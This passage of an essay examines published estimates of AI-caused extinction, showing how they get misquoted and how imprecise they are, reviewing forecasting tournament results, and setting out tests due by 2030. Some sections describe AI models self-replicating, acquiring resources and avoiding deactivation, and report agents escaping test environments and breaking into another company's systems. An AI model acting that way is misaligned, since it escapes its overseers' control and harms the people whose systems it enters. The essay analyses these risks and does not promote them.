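The clearest case of a figure whose meaning has changed comes from Amodei, who runs Anthropic. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his podcast estimate of 10–25%, which combined the risk of the model itself going wrong with the risk of something going wrong with people, organizations and countries. That might include a war that ruined several countries, and perhaps a lasting dictatorship. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is vaguer still. Axios nevertheless listed this figure among those of influential people who had echoed Hubinger's warning of extinction. Amodei didn't say whether most of his 25% would involve mass death.

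Bengio gave a 20% estimate in 2023, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes it immediately after a public statement about the risk of extinction. A reader could easily take the 20% as the probability of extinction, although the quoted words don't mention deaths.

Christiano's own statement distinguished loss of control from extinction, but Chivers (2026) cites his concern about losing control "in the very near term" under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

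Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, did refer specifically to death. He told the BBC's Newsnight that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, and confirmed it when the interviewer asked, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. He seems to have been accepting a figure already in circulation rather than giving a new one. Estimates of 10–20% and 50% are also attributed to him. *The three main doctrines* takes the 50% from a Wikipedia list and describes the whole list as estimates of human extinction, although Wikipedia defines p(doom) more broadly, as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes".

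Irving (2026), who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to death most clearly. He wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, "I believe there’s about a 50% chance we all die", and gave smarter-than-human AI as the cause. His estimate for mass death from AI must therefore be at least about 50%, though the deaths could come at any time. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also specified extinction, giving a chance of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

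Irving and Nanda appeared in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts, and that those who agreed mostly had something they wanted to say. Palisade accepts that the speakers aren't representative. Irving's and Nanda's figures are easier to interpret than the Summit survey's 25%, but they don't show any better what AI researchers in general believe.

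Even a figure that is specifically about extinction can lose an important condition when people repeat it. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70% chance of extinction within three years, but according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he was assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. His overall probability would also depend on how likely he thinks governments or companies are to act, and how much he thinks that would help.

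## How stable and how testable these numbers are

Even a probability quoted with its outcome, deadline and conditions can be a rough guess. Christiano told readers of his 2023 breakdown to treat the percentages as having half a significant figure. He wrote that he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days, usually without new evidence.

### What a difference of ten points can mean

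These answers are easier to compare as odds, which are the chance that something happens relative to the chance that it doesn't. A 50% probability is odds of 1 to 1, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The odds double between 33% and 50%, and double again between 50% and 66%. If Christiano's answers vary as much at lower probabilities, an estimate that is typically 20% could come out anywhere between 11% and 33% (derived). Going from 15% to 25% also roughly doubles the odds, so one person could give both figures in the same week without having learned anything, and two people who give them may not disagree.

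The same goes for small differences within one breakdown. Christiano gave 11% to mass death from takeover and 9% to mass death from other causes, a difference too small to show which he thought more likely. The 50% chance of mass death given takeover, derived from the same breakdown, is just as imprecise. He said that only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI was related to his job, and that he had thought about the other figures a bit in passing. He advised readers against deferring to the 15%, and even more strongly against deferring to the rest.

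A reader suggested that he publish his average answer and its usual range instead of one day's figure. That would be an improvement, but the range would only show how much his judgement varies, not how accurate it is.

Daily variation can't explain the largest disagreements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the final median for existential catastrophe was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics, a difference in odds of about 200 times. Many of the participants doubted the precision or reliability of their figures. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Stella, from the concerned group, calling hers a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and Gus, a sceptic, saying that long-term forecasts of this kind are very unreliable. The sceptics' lowest forecast was one in a billion at the start and one in a million at the end. This change may be due to one sceptic correcting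 a typing error. Nobody has a record of predictions that could show which of those two probabilities is more accurate.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some shorter-range forecasts can be checked. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts from the 2022 tournament with outcomes for 38 of its 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

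| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

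These four results are weaker evidence than they seem, because they all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Someone who misjudged that improvement would have got all four wrong.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' error was larger. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but they were more accurate only in the field where progress was fast.

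Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

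The tournament's organisers found that the correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero. The superforecasters' good records and the experts' better results on AI therefore give no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction by AI, which was 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts.

Several sceptics gave low figures partly because they thought AI would take a long time to become dangerous. AI has so far improved faster than they expected, which weakens that reason. But faster progress doesn't show that AIs would want to kill people or be able to, so a sceptic could accept having been wrong about the pace and raise the estimate only slightly.

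Superforecasters have since changed their minds about how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their rating of AI's likely impact by about twice as much as experts did. In the spring survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Both groups may still be underestimating the pace. They expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from one and a half when the survey opened. Before it closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes.

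People who worry about AI have also underestimated it. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, then studied Anthropic and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's contribution. Greenblatt's highest figure was at the bottom of METR's range of about 1.3 to 3.

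#### Forecasts made decades ahead

Very little evidence exists on forecasts that look this far ahead. Most research on forecasting covers political questions that resolve within two years. In one large project that compared superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days. When the 2023 study took place, the year 2100 was more than a hundred times further away than that.

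The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues have tested some forecasts over 25 years. According to a summary by Rosenberg and colleagues, experts did better than simple extrapolation from past rates on at least some kinds of question, but they were much less accurate than on forecasts of two years or less. This is mildly encouraging for estimates that run to the 2040s. But the 25-year forecasts concerned slow-moving political trends, and nobody knows how accurate forecasts are over 75 years or for events without precedent.

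Even the outcome might not settle which group was right. The concerned group gave an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe, and the sceptics gave 99.88%, so reaching 2100 without one would favour the sceptics by only about 1.25 to 1 (derived). A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by more than 160 to 1, but it might leave no survivors to compare the forecasts.

### The search for questions that 2030 could settle

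The 2023 study therefore looked for earlier tests. Participants and organisers thought of about 250 developments that might change people's minds, most of which would be settled by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising, then about an hour on each of four refined versions. For each one, they estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely an existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if it did.

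The researchers could then calculate the estimate for the case where it didn't happen, because a consistent forecaster's present estimate is the average of the estimates for the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. By the same rule, a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later raising that figure above 1%.

The question that most reduced the disagreement between the two groups was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could devise effective ways to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid being deactivated while operating in the wild. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic 1%.

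#### Blake and Yael's disagreement

The researchers measured the effect by comparing every sceptic with every concerned participant, for a total of 121 pairs. The median pair was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, present estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
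| Catastrophe if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A "yes" would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. A "no" would bring them closer. To find the average effect, the researchers combined the pair's two probabilities of a "yes" by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.17%. The expected gap is then

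0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

This is about one point less than the present gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report a gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%, which is slightly larger than the reduction the rounded inputs give. Either way, the best question in the study would reduce the disagreement by only about a twentieth.

Even that small reduction depends on whose probability we use. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points (derived) with Yael's 31.5% but falls to 20.9 with Blake's 15%. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a "no" is more likely than Yael does.

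Blake was less moved than most sceptics. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes", a tenfold increase that still leaves most of the gap. Some concerned participants would become less worried, because a "yes" would mean evaluators had found the danger in time. James, a sceptic, pointed out that the models might only barely have the three abilities, and people would probably strengthen their safeguards after the discovery.

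#### What else would change their minds

Each group's most informative question was about its own peers. Sceptics would update most if, in 2030, the median superforecaster put extinction by AI at 5% or higher. Concerned participants would update most if at least three of five alignment researchers, including Christiano, Ngo and Shah, halved their estimates of existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median would fall to 6% if that happened and rise to about 32% if it didn't. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change, so the answer would probably widen the disagreement.

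Surprisingly, the median participant in each group would not change their estimate if US economic growth averaged at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Some thought 4% too ordinary to mean much, and others saw no clear link between growth and danger. A rate of 4% is also far below the 19% or so in Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff. But the result suggests that the early economic signs of such a takeoff wouldn't bring the two groups' estimates closer together.

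Participants considered one development at a time, so the study can't show how people would react if several surprising things happened at once. Participants could also imagine very different versions of the same event. For example, a worried person may picture an AI that resists being shut down as one that fights off a government, while a sceptic may picture something that only technically meets the definition.

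### Where the questions stand in late 2026

AI has moved closer to a "yes" on the replication question. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simplified versions of the tasks that self-replication requires, such as buying computing power. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

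That assessment is a year old. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies in early 2026 could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation, but couldn't have kept a large one hidden from an active investigation or withstood a determined effort to shut it down. On that evidence, the models still lacked the third ability in the question.

Then in the summer OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their test environments and broken into another company's systems. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026). She meant how far the agents had got, not the probability of takeover or death. Escaping a test environment also does not amount to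 evading deactivation in the wild. But the incident makes Yael's 31.5% look more reasonable than the median sceptic's 1%, with four years left.

The question may never get a clear answer, because evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether a model had met the standard. UK AISI tests the component tasks separately and cautions that a model that passed them all might still be unable to replicate from start to finish. Measurement is also getting harder as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found this for abilities that matter to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

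Another of the 2023 questions asked whether AI would create and deploy new AI software on its own. The concerned group's median probability was 10% and the sceptics' was 2%, and all but one participant would become more worried if it happened. AI now does much more of this work. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) describes testimony in which the head of the safety organisation Apollo Research said that Claude, Anthropic's model, leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. That is still well short of AI developing its successors alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold for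 automated research.

A third question, about AI solving novel mathematical problems, now looks almost certain to resolve "yes". Hobbhahn also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model produced a machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. In 2023 the concerned group gave a "yes" a 10% chance and the sceptics gave it 20%. Yet the answer would make little difference to the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe, which would be 0.12% after a "yes" and 0.10% after a "no".

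These developments have had less visible effect on estimates of deaths than on estimates of takeover and timing. Christiano's new figures from September 2026 are for loss of control. The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger's estimate for human extinction without an earlier figure to compare it with, so readers can't tell from it whether the year's events changed his mind.

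The main 2030 questions, which cover AI capabilities, government responses and expert opinion, would also provide little evidence about how many people a takeover would kill. The most relevant is probably the one on whether superforecasters will expect a technology capable of causing extinction to exist by 2100. The median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would be 0.75% after a "yes" and 0.19% after a "no". But that question is about the means of killing people, while Greenblatt and Soares disagree mainly about whether AIs in power would bother to keep people alive. No test proposed in the study would settle that disagreement. The researchers also did not ask how the outcomes of these questions would change the groups' estimates of 32% and 1% for AI killing over 60% of people.

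### Whether to publish such numbers

One objection to publishing these figures is that they look more exact than they are. Christiano's 22% is a guess but sounds like the result of a calculation. Rounding, for example to "about one in five", would help, but his component estimates would no longer add up neatly, and readers might mistake that for an error.

Deference may be a more serious problem. If people mainly watch respected peers, a famous person's guess can spread through a community and be mistaken for independent agreement. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants expected their peers to change their minds in response to important new information, which would make it sensible to follow them. But following peers is sensible only if some of them examine the evidence themselves.

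Every average depends on who answers. Adding participants from either side of the 2023 study would have moved a combined average even if nobody changed their mind, so it is better to report the groups separately, as the researchers did.

Others doubt that the exact number matters for decisions. One participant thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Christiano likewise said that it mattered whether the chance of everyone dying after a takeover was 10%, 50% or 90%, but that it made little difference to his own priorities. This reasoning works for deciding whether to take the danger seriously, but less well for deciding how much to spend or how long to delay a useful technology, because a 25-fold difference in probability could easily change those decisions.

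The best argument for publishing numbers is that they help people find out where they disagree. One commenter, who put the chance of an irreversibly damaged future at 80–90%, read Christiano's breakdown, which put it at 46%, and said he had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than 50%. They still disagreed, but by less than the commenter had supposed, because he had been comparing his estimate with one for a narrower outcome.

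Another reader's 95% chance of disaster without effective governance seemed to conflict with Christiano's 50% chance of takeover if nobody tried to prevent it. When they compared conditions, the reader explained that he was assuming whatever people tried had not been enough. That assumption already makes disaster much more likely, so part of the 45-point difference came from the different conditions. The rest came from a disagreement about how hard AI is to align. They could separate the two causes only because each had given a number and stated his assumptions.
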